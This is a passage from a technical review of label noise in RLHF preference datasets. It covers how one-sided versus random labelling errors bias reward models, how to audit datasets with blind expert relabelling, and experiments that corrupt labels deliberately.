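The example is artificial, and Shapira and colleagues prove a condition that rules out a reversal. If all the recorded and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are off by ε on average, the learned reward favours agreement whenever the average log-odds exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of two percentage points, this threshold is about 0.22, which the average log-odds of 0.905 in the polish example would far exceed.

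### How hard a mislabelled pair pulls

Suppose the model scores the better response *m* higher than the worse one. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to *m* is −(1 − σ(*m*)) if the label is correct and σ(*m*) if it is wrong, so a correct label pushes *m* up in training and a wrong label pushes it down.

| Lead of the better response | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a wrong label | Correct labels needed to offset a wrong one |
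|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 55 |

A single wrong label therefore pulls harder on a clear pair than on a close one, but never more than twice as hard. Errors on close comparisons do damage because they are the most common. When judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they make just enough errors at each margin for the pull of the wrong labels to balance the pull of the correct ones. Only errors beyond that number, or errors that consistently favour one kind of response, change the fit.

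A wrong label changes the weight on each feature in proportion to the figure in the table multiplied by the pair's gap in that feature. In a close pair with a quality gap of 0.5 and a polish gap of 1, it changes the polish weight twice as much as the quality weight. In a clear pair with a quality gap of 2 and a polish gap of 1, it changes the polish weight half as much as the quality weight. Because the responses in a close pair differ little in quality, most of the error goes into the weights on surface features.

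A different loss changes how the pull varies with the margin. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes Soft-TAC, which replaces the logistic loss with a curve that flattens when the model strongly disagrees with a label. With its sensitivity set to 1, the pull of a wrong label is 0.79 at a lead of 0.5, 0.07 at a lead of 2 and 0.001 at a lead of 4.

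Muslimani and colleagues compared the logistic loss with Soft-TAC in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They trained a linear reward on 1,429 pairs of laps, always labelling the faster lap as better, and let training adjust only the weight on progress along the track. That weight settled at 0.5 with the logistic loss and reached 7.0 with Soft-TAC. They attribute the difference to pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order. Under the logistic loss, the large gradients from these pairs cancelled those from the correctly ranked pairs, so the weight stopped growing. Agents trained on the Soft-TAC reward finished a lap in roughly four and a half minutes, about seven seconds faster than those trained on the logistic reward. The labels followed lap times exactly, so the ranking errors arose because the reward was too simple to fit them, which affects the weights much as mislabelling does. In three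 simpler control tasks, the performance differences between the two losses were not statistically significant.

Soft-TAC mostly discounts wrong labels on clear pairs, while wrong labels on close pairs keep most of their influence. However, Muslimani and colleagues prove that in the limit of very high sensitivity, label noise does not change the best reward, even if judges make more errors on similar pairs. Their proof assumes that some available reward can rank every pair correctly and that judges are wrong less than half the time on each pair. The polish example breaks the second assumption, because judges choose the worse response 60% of the time when it is more polished.

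### When random errors ruin a linear fit

In the polish example, random flips left the polish weight at zero because the better response was more polished as often as it was less polished. Suppose instead that it is more polished in three quarters of the close pairs, with the 30% random flips unchanged. If there are equal numbers of clear and close pairs, and the two responses in each clear pair are equally polished, the fit gives polish a weight of −0.14, even though the judges have no opinion about polish. The flips have lowered the better response's win rate on close pairs to 55%, which is less than the quality weight alone would predict. A small penalty on polish lowers the predicted win rate in most close pairs, because the better response is usually the more polished one.

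Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, prove that this kind of failure can leave a model no more accurate than guessing. Their theorem covers linear models and a broad family of convex losses that fall smoothly to zero as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. The family includes the logistic loss, as Long and Servedio (2021) note in *The perils of being unhinged*. For every loss in the family and every rate of random label flips strictly between zero and one half, the 2009 paper constructs a dataset that some linear rule classifies perfectly, but on which the linear model that minimizes the loss under those flips gets half the examples wrong.

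The dataset has only four examples. All have positive labels before the flips and the model has no constant term, so it translates directly into pairs in which the first response is better:

- one clear pair, with a quality gap of 1 and equal polish;
- two close pairs, in which the better response leads by a small amount γ in quality and trails by γ in polish;
- one close pair, in which the better response leads by γ in quality and by 5γ in polish.

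Ranking by quality alone orders all four pairs correctly. But with γ = 0.05 and 10% of labels flipped at random, the best logistic fit has a quality weight of 2.92 and a polish weight of 3.54. It ranks the worse response higher in the two close pairs where the better response is less polished.

The flipped labels on the clear pair cause the failure. If the quality weight were 20, each of those labels would add about 20 to the loss, so the weight has to stay near 3. At that weight, a quality gap of 0.05 gives a lead of only 0.15, but the close pairs need a lead of 2.2 to match the 90% of their labels that favour the better response. Extra weight on polish raises the lead in the last pair by more than it lowers the leads in the other two combined. Long and Servedio describe this as a forced choice between many errors that each add little to the loss and a few that each add a lot. They also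 show that neither stopping training early nor limiting the total size of the weights helps.

A loss chosen for its resistance to random label flips can still produce an inaccurate classifier. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) proposed the "unhinged" loss, which falls linearly and without limit as confidence in the right answer grows. If the length of the weight vector is limited, this loss gives the same linear classifier with or without random flips. But Long and Servedio found a simple dataset on which that classifier is wrong half the time even when every label is correct. The unhinged loss falls as much when the model gains confidence on an example it already gets right as when it makes the same progress on one it gets wrong.

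Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute the original failure to the linear model. They prove that decision trees and several other flexible models, trained on the same noisy data with the same kind of loss, learn the right answer at any noise level below one half. The peer-reviewed version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), reaches the same conclusion. Menon and colleagues similarly warn that their theorem on equal flips may fail when the model cannot represent every possible scoring rule.

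A developer who freezes a language model and trains only a linear scoring layer on top is therefore more exposed to random errors than one who trains the whole network. But training the whole network doesn't protect against one-sided errors, because with enough labels, a more flexible model matches the recorded win rates more closely, including the 60% rate at which a worse but more polished response wins close comparisons.

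## Checking a preference dataset for one-sided errors

Because a flexible reward model will reproduce any lean in its labels, a developer should look for the lean before fitting the model. This takes a second set of judgements, from people who apply the designer's standard more carefully than the original judges did. The check has four steps:

1. Estimate the margin of every pair and sort the pairs into bands, such as close, medium and clear.
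2. Draw a random sample from each band and ask experts to choose the better response in each pair without seeing the original label.
3. Split each band into two groups, one where the experts prefer the response with the surface feature and one where they prefer the other response.
4. In each group, count how often the original label differs from the experts' choice, and compare the two rates.

In this example, the surface feature is polish, and the experts prefer the plain response in half of the close pairs. The table shows three datasets with the same overall error rate.

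| In the close band | No lean | Mild lean | Strong lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate where the plain response is better | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Error rate where the polished response is better | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Overall error rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Comparisons won by the polished response | 50% | 55% | 70% |

An audit that reported only the overall rate would treat these datasets as equally good. The last row can't replace the experts either, because polished responses would also win 70% of comparisons under perfect labelling if they really were better in 70% of pairs. (Shapira and colleagues use such win rates to predict what a policy will do, which is a separate question.)

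The bands matter because quality and polish often go together. A Bradley-Terry judge with no preference for polish errs on 38% of pairs with a quality gap of 0.5 and 10% of pairs with a gap of 2.2. If the small gap applies to half of the pairs where the plain response is better, but only a fifth of the pairs where the polished response is better, the judge errs on 24% of the first group and 16% of the second. Without bands, this difference would look like a preference for polish.

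Sometimes the feature and quality are so closely correlated that sorting can't separate them. In the legal tasks of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better outputs were usually longer. The researchers regenerated the worse output in 300 pairs to reverse which was longer, and asked returning annotators to judge the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the better outputs' original advantage over chance was associated with length. They don't call all of this bias, since a careful legal answer may need more words.

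### How many pairs to relabel

To distinguish error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

relabelled pairs, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 25% and 35%, the formula gives (1.27 + 0.54)²/0.01, or about 330 pairs per group. That is 660 pairs for one band and about 2,000 for three. Distinguishing 25% from 30% takes about 1,250 per group.

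These totals assume the two groups are the same size, but a developer doesn't know in advance which response the experts will prefer. If the experts prefer the plain response in only 30% of pairs, the developer has to relabel 1,100 pairs to get 330 of that kind. Pairs whose responses are equally polished don't count towards either group.

### Who does the relabelling

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of label errors in existing datasets, describes a suitable procedure. Two experts labelled the examples independently, in random order, without seeing the original label or any model's prediction. They then discussed the examples on which they differed and reached agreement in nearly all cases. Of the labels that changed during the discussion, 69.3% changed in the same direction, which the researchers attribute to contradictions in the text that one expert had missed at first.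 A single pass by an expert can therefore contain one-sided errors, because it is easier to miss a flaw than to see one that isn't there.

Random mistakes by the experts do little harm to the comparison. Suppose the true error rates are 35% and 25%, and the experts choose the wrong response in 10% of pairs at random. These mistakes put pairs in the wrong group, which raises the measured rates to 39% and 29% but leaves the difference at 10 points. The required sample rises only to about 350 per group.

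The problem is more serious if the experts share a bias with the original judges. If the experts wrongly prefer the polished response in 20% of the pairs where the plain one is better, and make no other mistakes, the measured rates are 35% and 32%. The audit then misses most of the bias in the dataset.

Experts are also less consistent on some qualities than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies on several scales. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.80 for how well a reply soothes but only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64) for a scale called Endorse. An audit should therefore report how often its experts agree within each band.

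Relabelling with language models is cheaper, but the results depend heavily on which model is used. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test portion of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the human label wrong in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs and in 31.5% of pairs that an automatic score had flagged as suspicious. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same pairs, any two of the three models agreed on only 60% to 68% of them. The models differed mainly in their threshold of evidence for marking a label wrong, so the 18.4% figure partly reflects Gemini's threshold.

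### What annotator agreement can and can't show

Many datasets come with an agreement rate instead of an expert audit. Wang and colleagues cite two such rates. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6%. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reports that 50 newly recruited crowd workers matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

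None of these figures is an error rate. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, 63% agreement would mean the crowd workers were wrong 37% of the time. If both groups made mistakes independently and equally often, each would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

A shared lean can even raise agreement. Of the two judges described earlier, who each made 80 errors in 200 close comparisons, one had no lean and the other favoured polish. Two independent judges like the first would agree on 52% of the pairs, and two like the second on 60%. A developer who chose annotators for their agreement would therefore hire the biased ones. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) found a similar mismatch between agreement and quality when an expert reviewed human and machine coding of qualitative data without knowing the source. On several codes, the human coders agreed fairly well with one another, but the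 expert endorsed the machine's version more often.

Asking annotators to explain their choices doesn't solve the problem. Wu's participants chose which of two responses was better and then wrote a justification, but in 200 trials the justification page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They didn't notice the swap in 91% of those trials, and many justified the rejected response by praising its content.

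Repeat judgements by the same person are more informative, because they separate inconsistency from differences of opinion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to judge the same pairs again after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties, someone with a fixed preference who recorded it wrongly 20% of the time would be equally consistent. Consistency was low for choices first marked "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the comparisons where one-sided errors are most likely to matter.

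*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the closest recent study of experts and crowds, compared text annotations by crowd workers and language models with those by the human coders of 14 published papers. On Krippendorff's alpha, another measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the crowd averaged 0.199 and the language models 0.329. The crowd and the coders tended to find the same texts ambiguous, which suggests that a split crowd vote is a reasonable sign of a close call. However, the study doesn't compare preferences between responses at different margins, so it can't show whether crowd workers favour the more polished response when quality is nearly equal.

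### Estimating margins with reward models

The first step of the audit requires a margin for every pair, but experts can't rate a whole dataset. Wang and colleagues estimated margins in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference over the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average. For one question about how to study efficiently, the chosen response scored 5.86 points lower than the rejected one.

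They then ranked the held-out pairs by this average and asked GPT-4 to label them.

| Group of 500 held-out pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the human label |
|---|---|
| Highest average margin | 95.6% |
| Average margin near zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest average margin | 16.4% |

Pairs in the lowest group have large negative margins, meaning the models score the rejected response well above the chosen one, so these are not close comparisons. An audit should therefore sort pairs by the size of the estimated margin and ignore its sign. Sorting by the signed margin would put labels that look wrong in one band and labels that look right in another, whatever the judges' tastes.

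Wang and colleagues split the training set into tenths by average margin and trained a separate reward model on each. On held-out pairs, models trained on either of the bottom two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The remaining tenths all produced useful models, but the top tenth didn't produce the best one. Training loss on the top tenth quickly fell to zero, and Wang and colleagues think the model was learning surface patterns.

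Reversing the labels in the bottom 20% of pairs made those data useful for training, and so did label smoothing, which treats each label as only partly certain. If *p* is the model's probability for the recorded winner, the smoothed loss is −(1 − α) log *p* − α log(1 − *p*), where α is the assumed probability that the label is wrong. But smoothing had almost no effect on pairs ranked between 30% and 40% from the bottom, where the two responses score about the same. Both methods mainly helped with pairs in which the recorded winner scored well below the other response, and did little for close comparisons.

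The results also depended on who labelled the test data. On the original held-out labels, ordinary training beat the methods that reversed or smoothed suspect labels. On GPT-4's labels, and on pairs where GPT-4 and the humans agreed, the accuracy of ordinary training fluctuated, while the other methods were steadier and better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training was fitting the annotators' mistakes. They also trained policies without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The corrected reward models made this training more stable. They also clearly improved responses to harmful prompts, as judged by GPT-4, with a smaller gain on helpfulness.

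This is good evidence that many HH-RLHF labels conflict with the rest of the dataset. It doesn't show which way the judges are biased, because Wang and colleagues didn't check whether error rates depended on which response had a particular surface feature.

### The circularity in those margins

Margins from a model trained on the same labels can hide the bias the audit is meant to find. In the earlier polish example, the close pairs all had a true quality gap of 0.5, but the fitted model gave polish a weight of 0.905. It therefore estimates a gap of 0.405 where the plain response is better and 1.405 where the polished one is. If the audit treats only pairs with an estimated gap below 1 as close, it includes all the pairs where the plain response is better and none where the polished one is, so it can't compare the two groups.

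Using negative margins to find and correct one-sided errors makes them worse. In the 200 close comparisons, the judge who favoured polish made 80 errors, 60 of them in favour of the polished response. The model scores the polished response higher in every pair, so all 60 wins by plain responses have negative margins, although 40 of them are correct. Reversing these 60 labels would raise the number of errors from 80 to 100, all in favour of polish.

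Averaging ten models doesn't help find one-sided errors, because all ten have learned the same bias. Scoring each pair with a model that wasn't trained on it doesn't help either if the same judges labelled the rest of the data. This keeps the model from memorising individual labels, but the judges' shared preference for polish is present in every part of the dataset.

The labels used as ground truth can have the same problem. For *RLTHF* (2025), a method for directing human effort to difficult pairs, researchers trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed every label that conflicted with the model's predictions, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF. They used the resulting labels as ground truth in all their experiments. They checked that policies trained on the reversed labels won more comparisons, but ground truth made this way can't reveal a bias that the reward model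 shares with the annotators.

Other signs of a small margin don't require a fitted model:

- Judges can say how strongly they prefer a response, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.
- Their reading behaviour may help. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with each other more often.
- The models that wrote the responses may be closely matched. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that language-model judges agreed least when comparing responses from two sizes of the same model, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B.

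These signs are crude but good enough for choosing which pairs to relabel. The experts can then rate the quality gap in each pair as they relabel it, and the developer can use their ratings to set the final bands.

### Ambiguous pairs in HH-RLHF

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two public reward models from OpenAssistant, one trained without HH-RLHF and one with it. The model trained without HH-RLHF scored the recorded winner higher in 57% of the dataset's 160,800 pairs, and the model trained with it did so in 74%. The second model's scores still disagreed with 26% of the labels it had trained on, close to the quarter that Wang and colleagues found. This 26% includes the 8% of pairs on which the earlier model's scores had agreed with the human label.

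Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response as helpful or not and harmless or not, and inferred its preference from these marks. It had no preference in 73% of pairs. In the rest, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label 86% of the time when both reward models did, but only 34% of the time when neither did. Revel and colleagues suggest that some rejected responses were better than the chosen ones, and that other pairs were too similar to choose between reliably. When they inspected pairs themselves, they also found some in which the two responses were hard to tell apart.

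The 73% probably overstates how many pairs are ambiguous. Two answers can both count as helpful even when one is much more helpful than the other, and yes-or-no marks don't record the difference. Revel and colleagues also warn that using one language model to assess another can be circular. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may agree with each other and disagree with the humans because the models have learned similar preferences.

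One test looked at tone, a surface feature. A language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning, and the later reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewriting made the preferred response less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the other response rose by 13%. The test shows that tone affects the learned reward, but not whether the annotators' labels caused this.

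A reward model's disagreement with a quarter of the labels isn't evidence that the labelling errors are one-sided. If every pair had a quality gap of 1.1, an unbiased Bradley-Terry judge would choose the worse response 25% of the time, and a perfect reward model would disagree with all those labels.

### Do noise estimates measure error?

More recent estimates for HH-RLHF are even higher. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program for finding label errors, on five public datasets. Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier trained on the data confidently predicts a different one.

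| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | Humans | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and language model | 1.4% |

Pan and colleagues treat the flagged share as an estimate of the noise rate, but say little about how they prepared the data. They list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of pairs in *SEAL*. Their paper is about scoring single responses, so they may have labelled every winner "good" and every loser "bad".

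Turning comparisons into single labels could produce a high error estimate even if every comparison were correct. Suppose that quality is normally distributed and an accurate classifier calls a response good if it is above the median. If the two responses in a pair vary independently, both fall on the same side of the median half the time, and one of their two labels then looks wrong, so 25% of all labels look wrong. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8 in quality, the share rises to 40%. The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF could therefore come largely from this conversion.

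A low estimate doesn't rule out one-sided errors either, because a classifier can learn a consistent bias and predict the biased labels with confidence. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback so widespread that correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found it months after the release by inspecting the data by hand.

Even without these problems, some flagged labels would reflect honest disagreement. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, argues that many effects of length and style come from ordinary human judgement and shouldn't count as annotation errors. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) similarly treats disagreements between experts as something to study as well as clean up. Whether a preference for a friendly tone is an error depends on the designer's standard. If the standard doesn't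 include friendliness, labels that reward it are wrong even when the judges sincerely prefer the friendlier answer.

Cleanlab has no access to the designer's standard, so its estimates can't distinguish these cases. Experts who judge the pairs blind can, if they have clear instructions about what the designer wants. If they still disagree after discussing a pair, recording it as ambiguous is better than forcing a label.

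### Leans that come from working conditions

Annotators' emotional state might also cause one-sided errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained distress may favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a share *f* of labels comes from distressed annotators, and distress raises their probability of choosing such a response by δ, the probability across all labels rises by *f*δ. With *f* = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a comparison that would otherwise split evenly splits 53% to 47%.

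This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no results, and their numbers are illustrative. Most of the evidence they cite for psychological strain comes from content moderation, not preference labelling. Their planned pilot would use 200 prompts to measure the emotional style of replies from three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B. It could show whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether annotators' distress caused any difference. The most direct test would check whether annotators favour validating responses more as their exposure to disturbing material grows, but it needs records that only the companies hold.

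Their statistical argument also affects the size of an ordinary audit. Labels from people who share a workplace or a habit aren't independent, so they carry less information than the same number of independent labels. If labels come in clusters of *n*, with a correlation of ρ within each cluster, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. For example, if each original judge supplied 20 of the labels in each audit group, and the correlation was 0.05, the audit would need about 640 pairs per group instead of 330. A developer who records who made each label, and when, can measure this correlation and compare error rates between shifts or contractors.

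## Testing reward models on deliberately corrupted labels

To measure how labelling errors affect a reward model, researchers add errors to a dataset deliberately. They can count the existing errors by auditing the dataset, but they can't measure the effect of those errors without an error-free copy to train on for comparison. They therefore start from labels they treat as correct, corrupt a fixed share of them in a chosen pattern, and train a reward model on each version of the dataset. Then they compare the reward models, or the policies trained on them.

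The pattern of labelling errors can matter more than the share of labels that are wrong. In the polish example, random flips on 30% of the close pairs left the polish weight at zero, while a smaller number of errors in favour of polish raised it to 0.905. Yet most tests use random flips. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a standard protocol in which a fixed share of pairs is picked at random and the winner and loser in each are swapped.

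Some simulated judges are more elaborate, but their errors still don't favour either side. The one in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) combines five faults, but it records nearly equal pairs as ties, so the closest comparisons contain no wrong labels. The theoretical analysis in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) includes a case where the probability of flipping a label rises to one half at the boundary, equally fast from both sides.

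### Why random flips barely lower accuracy

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure came from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, which lost too much accuracy to be called robust.

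The flips mostly made the models less confident. If each label has a 30% chance of being flipped, a response that should win 90% of its comparisons wins 66%. The model still ranks it first, but its lead in reward falls from 2.2 to 0.66. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so the smaller lead doesn't change it. A policy trained with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting model would move less, because the rewards for moving are smaller.

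Wu measured both effects on HH-RLHF, using reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. For the smaller model, the preferred response's average score lead over the rejected one halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at about 33%.

Wu also found that random errors can make a reward model depend more on a surface feature such as length. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about quality, but the model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with length. With the original labels, that correlation was 0.16. Wu used a different correlation measure for each figure, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Random swaps don't favour long answers, so the dependence on length probably comes from the network or its training.

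Wu then used the corrupted models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half the labels swapped chose no better than chance, according to the reward model trained on the original labels. But its own scores for the chosen responses rose as the number of candidates increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the responses were improving.

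### Flipping the comparisons with the smallest margins

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, concentrated the errors on close comparisons. They used three simulated locomotion tasks (Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped) and three robot-arm tasks (Sweep Into, Hammer and Button Press). A program compared pairs of trajectories (short recordings of movement) and labelled the one with the higher true reward as better. Li and colleagues then corrupted 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of these labels.

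For the margin pattern, the researchers ranked the pairs by the difference in learned reward between the two responses and flipped every label in the band where this difference was smallest. For comparison, they flipped the same share of labels uniformly at random.

The main experiments used RIME, a denoising method that Cheng and colleagues published in 2024. RIME keeps labels that are close to the reward model's own predictions and reverses labels that strongly conflict with them. The table gives the return, which is the total true reward the trained policy earned in an episode, averaged over five runs. In each cell, the first number is for uniform flips and the second for margin flips.

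| Task | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 848 / 918 | 633 / 674 | 363 / 498 | 120 / 113 |
| HalfCheetah | 652 / 550 | 555 / 455 | 473 / 182 | 309 / 2 |
| Quadruped | 575 / 460 | 328 / 340 | 313 / 195 | 102 / 120 |
| Sweep Into | 3,467 / 2,399 | 1,331 / 444 | 1,718 / 1,618 | 220 / 37 |
| Hammer | 4,058 / 2,568 | 2,616 / 1,212 | 2,391 / 860 | 972 / 451 |
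| Button Press | 3,806 / 3,215 | 3,395 / 2,781 | 2,782 / 865 | 1,238 / 68 |

Margin flips gave the lower return in 19 of the 24 comparisons. Walker was the main exception, with higher returns under margin flips at every level except 40%. Some of the differences are too small to interpret. In Sweep Into at 30%, the standard deviation under uniform flips was 2,078, larger than the average return. The drop in HalfCheetah at 30% is more convincing, because the standard deviations there were 83 and 114.

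### How RIME compared with methods that don't denoise

RIME is particularly weak at detecting wrong labels on close pairs. If one trajectory's predicted reward is 2 higher than the other's, a wrong label is easy to detect because it adds far more to the logistic loss than a correct one. If the difference is only 0.1, a wrong label adds 0.74 and a correct one 0.64, so no cutoff can separate them reliably.

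Li and colleagues repeated the tests with PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, three methods that take the labels as given, and the extra harm from margin flips largely disappeared. Margin flips gave a lower return than uniform flips in 11 of 24 comparisons for PEBBLE, 13 for RUNE and 10 for SURF. The total is 34 of 72, and we would expect about half if the two patterns were equally harmful. The table's results are therefore better evidence that RIME has a weakness than that close errors are more harmful in general.

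RIME still had the highest return of the four methods in 18 of 24 settings with uniform flips and in 13 of 24 with margin flips. With 40% margin flips, the highest error rate, it wasn't the best method on any task. Its return on HalfCheetah was 2, while the other methods' returns were between 171 and 211.

Li and colleagues assess RIME more harshly. Across all their structured error patterns in the locomotion tasks, they report that RIME was not the best method in 94% of cases in HalfCheetah, 63% in Walker and 56% in Quadruped. If four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah figure suggests that RIME was worse than its rivals.

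They also designed errors to evade RIME's denoising rule, by flipping the labels for which the wrong answer was closest to the reward model's prediction. These flips mostly confirmed mistakes the model was already making. In Button Press at a 30% error rate, the return was 714, compared with 2,782 under uniform flips. But in Walker, these errors did less harm than uniform flips at every error rate.

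Li and colleagues ran a further experiment on the Walker task, in which they used their knowledge of the error pattern and error rate to ignore the labels most likely to be wrong. This consistently outperformed RIME, but a developer with real labels would seldom know the pattern or the rate.

### Reversed labels without a preferred feature

These experiments use the current reward model to calculate the margin, so the affected band changes as the model learns. Early in training, the band may include pairs whose true quality is far apart. Every label within the band is wrong, so the guarantee for equal flip rates, which requires a rate below one half, doesn't apply there.

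In a simple example, ten trajectories are evenly spaced in quality. Each pair is compared once, and the label is flipped whenever the two trajectories are one or two places apart in the true ranking. This makes 17 of the 45 labels wrong, or 38%. A Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each trajectory ranks them by their number of wins. The best three trajectories each win seven comparisons, so they receive the same score. The worst three also tie, and the middle four stay in the right order.

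The reward model can no longer distinguish the best trajectory from the third best, which matters when the policy is already fairly good. But unlike the model in the polish example, it hasn't learned to reward a surface feature, because the flips depend only on closeness.

Another of Li's patterns does depend on a feature, because it flips labels on pairs that differ greatly in the torque applied to the robot's joints or in the movement of the robot arm's tip. But it flips them whether the trajectory with more torque is better or worse. If high torque usually accompanied poor movement, the flips could give high-torque trajectories extra wins, but only as a side effect of reversing the correct labels.

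### When structured errors were easier to handle

These torque and movement errors were often less harmful to RIME than uniform flips. In Walker, returns were higher with these errors at all four levels, and at 30% they were 625, compared with 363 for uniform flips. In Sweep Into at 30%, the return was 3,897, compared with 1,718 for uniform flips. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME could recognise the affected pairs because they had something obvious in common. But in HalfCheetah at 40%, these errors did more harm, with a return of 114 compared with 309 for uniform flips.

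Flipping labels on physically similar trajectories also did less harm than uniform flips in Walker at error rates of 20% and above. Li and colleagues reason that similar trajectories usually earn similar rewards, so mislabelling them does little harm. The manipulation tasks don't fit that explanation well, since flipping labels on similar trajectories gave lower returns than uniform flips in 10 of 12 comparisons.

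Combining similarity with a small learned margin was more damaging in some cases. In HalfCheetah at a 40% error rate, the return fell to almost zero. Li and colleagues report that one of the combined patterns was the most harmful about 70% of the time in the locomotion tasks. For combinations with torque, they tried several mixing weights and chose the one they considered best for each task and error rate. This may exaggerate the harm compared with a weight fixed in advance.

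They also used vision-language models as judges, to test errors that nobody had designed. In CartPole, where the policy has to balance a pole, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mislabelled 45.8% of pairs, but the policy still achieved a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for the same share of uniform flips. Most of the mistakes involved images that looked alike. A judge that can't distinguish two images may choose either one, so its mistakes partly cancel out, whereas the designed margin errors all favour the worse option.

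The larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B mislabelled only 7% of pairs, but the policy trained on its labels scored −158, worse than the −22 scored by the policy trained with 7% uniform flips. Li and colleagues ran the larger judges only once, so this reversal could be due to chance. In a harder football task, none of the policies trained on the judges' labels solved the task.

### Close pairs in language data

Wu ran a similar test on HH-RLHF, swapping 30% of the labels. Swapping those with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping those with the highest margins left it largely intact. The smaller model's preference changed on 40% of pairs after the low-margin swaps and on 23% after the high-margin swaps.

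This result is surprising because a wrong label on a clear pair shifts the reward more than one on a close pair. Wu also doesn't specify in the main text whether "lowest" means closest to zero or most negative. The difference matters because Wang and colleagues found that reversing labels with strongly negative margins made those data more useful. Wu's result is a reason to investigate errors on close pairs in language data, but it doesn't isolate a bias towards length or polish, since the swaps again covered a whole band.

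### Rating shifts that never reverse a pair

Some datasets record how much better one response is as well as which is better. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a reward model for such ratings in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. It learns cutoffs on the difference in reward between two responses, so a small difference might correspond to "slightly better" and a larger one to "better". They trained it on HelpSteer2, whose ratings run from −3 to 3, and corrupted the ratings either by moving them up or down one level with equal probability or by replacing them with random levels.

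The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better response.

| Ratings corrupted | One-level shift | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

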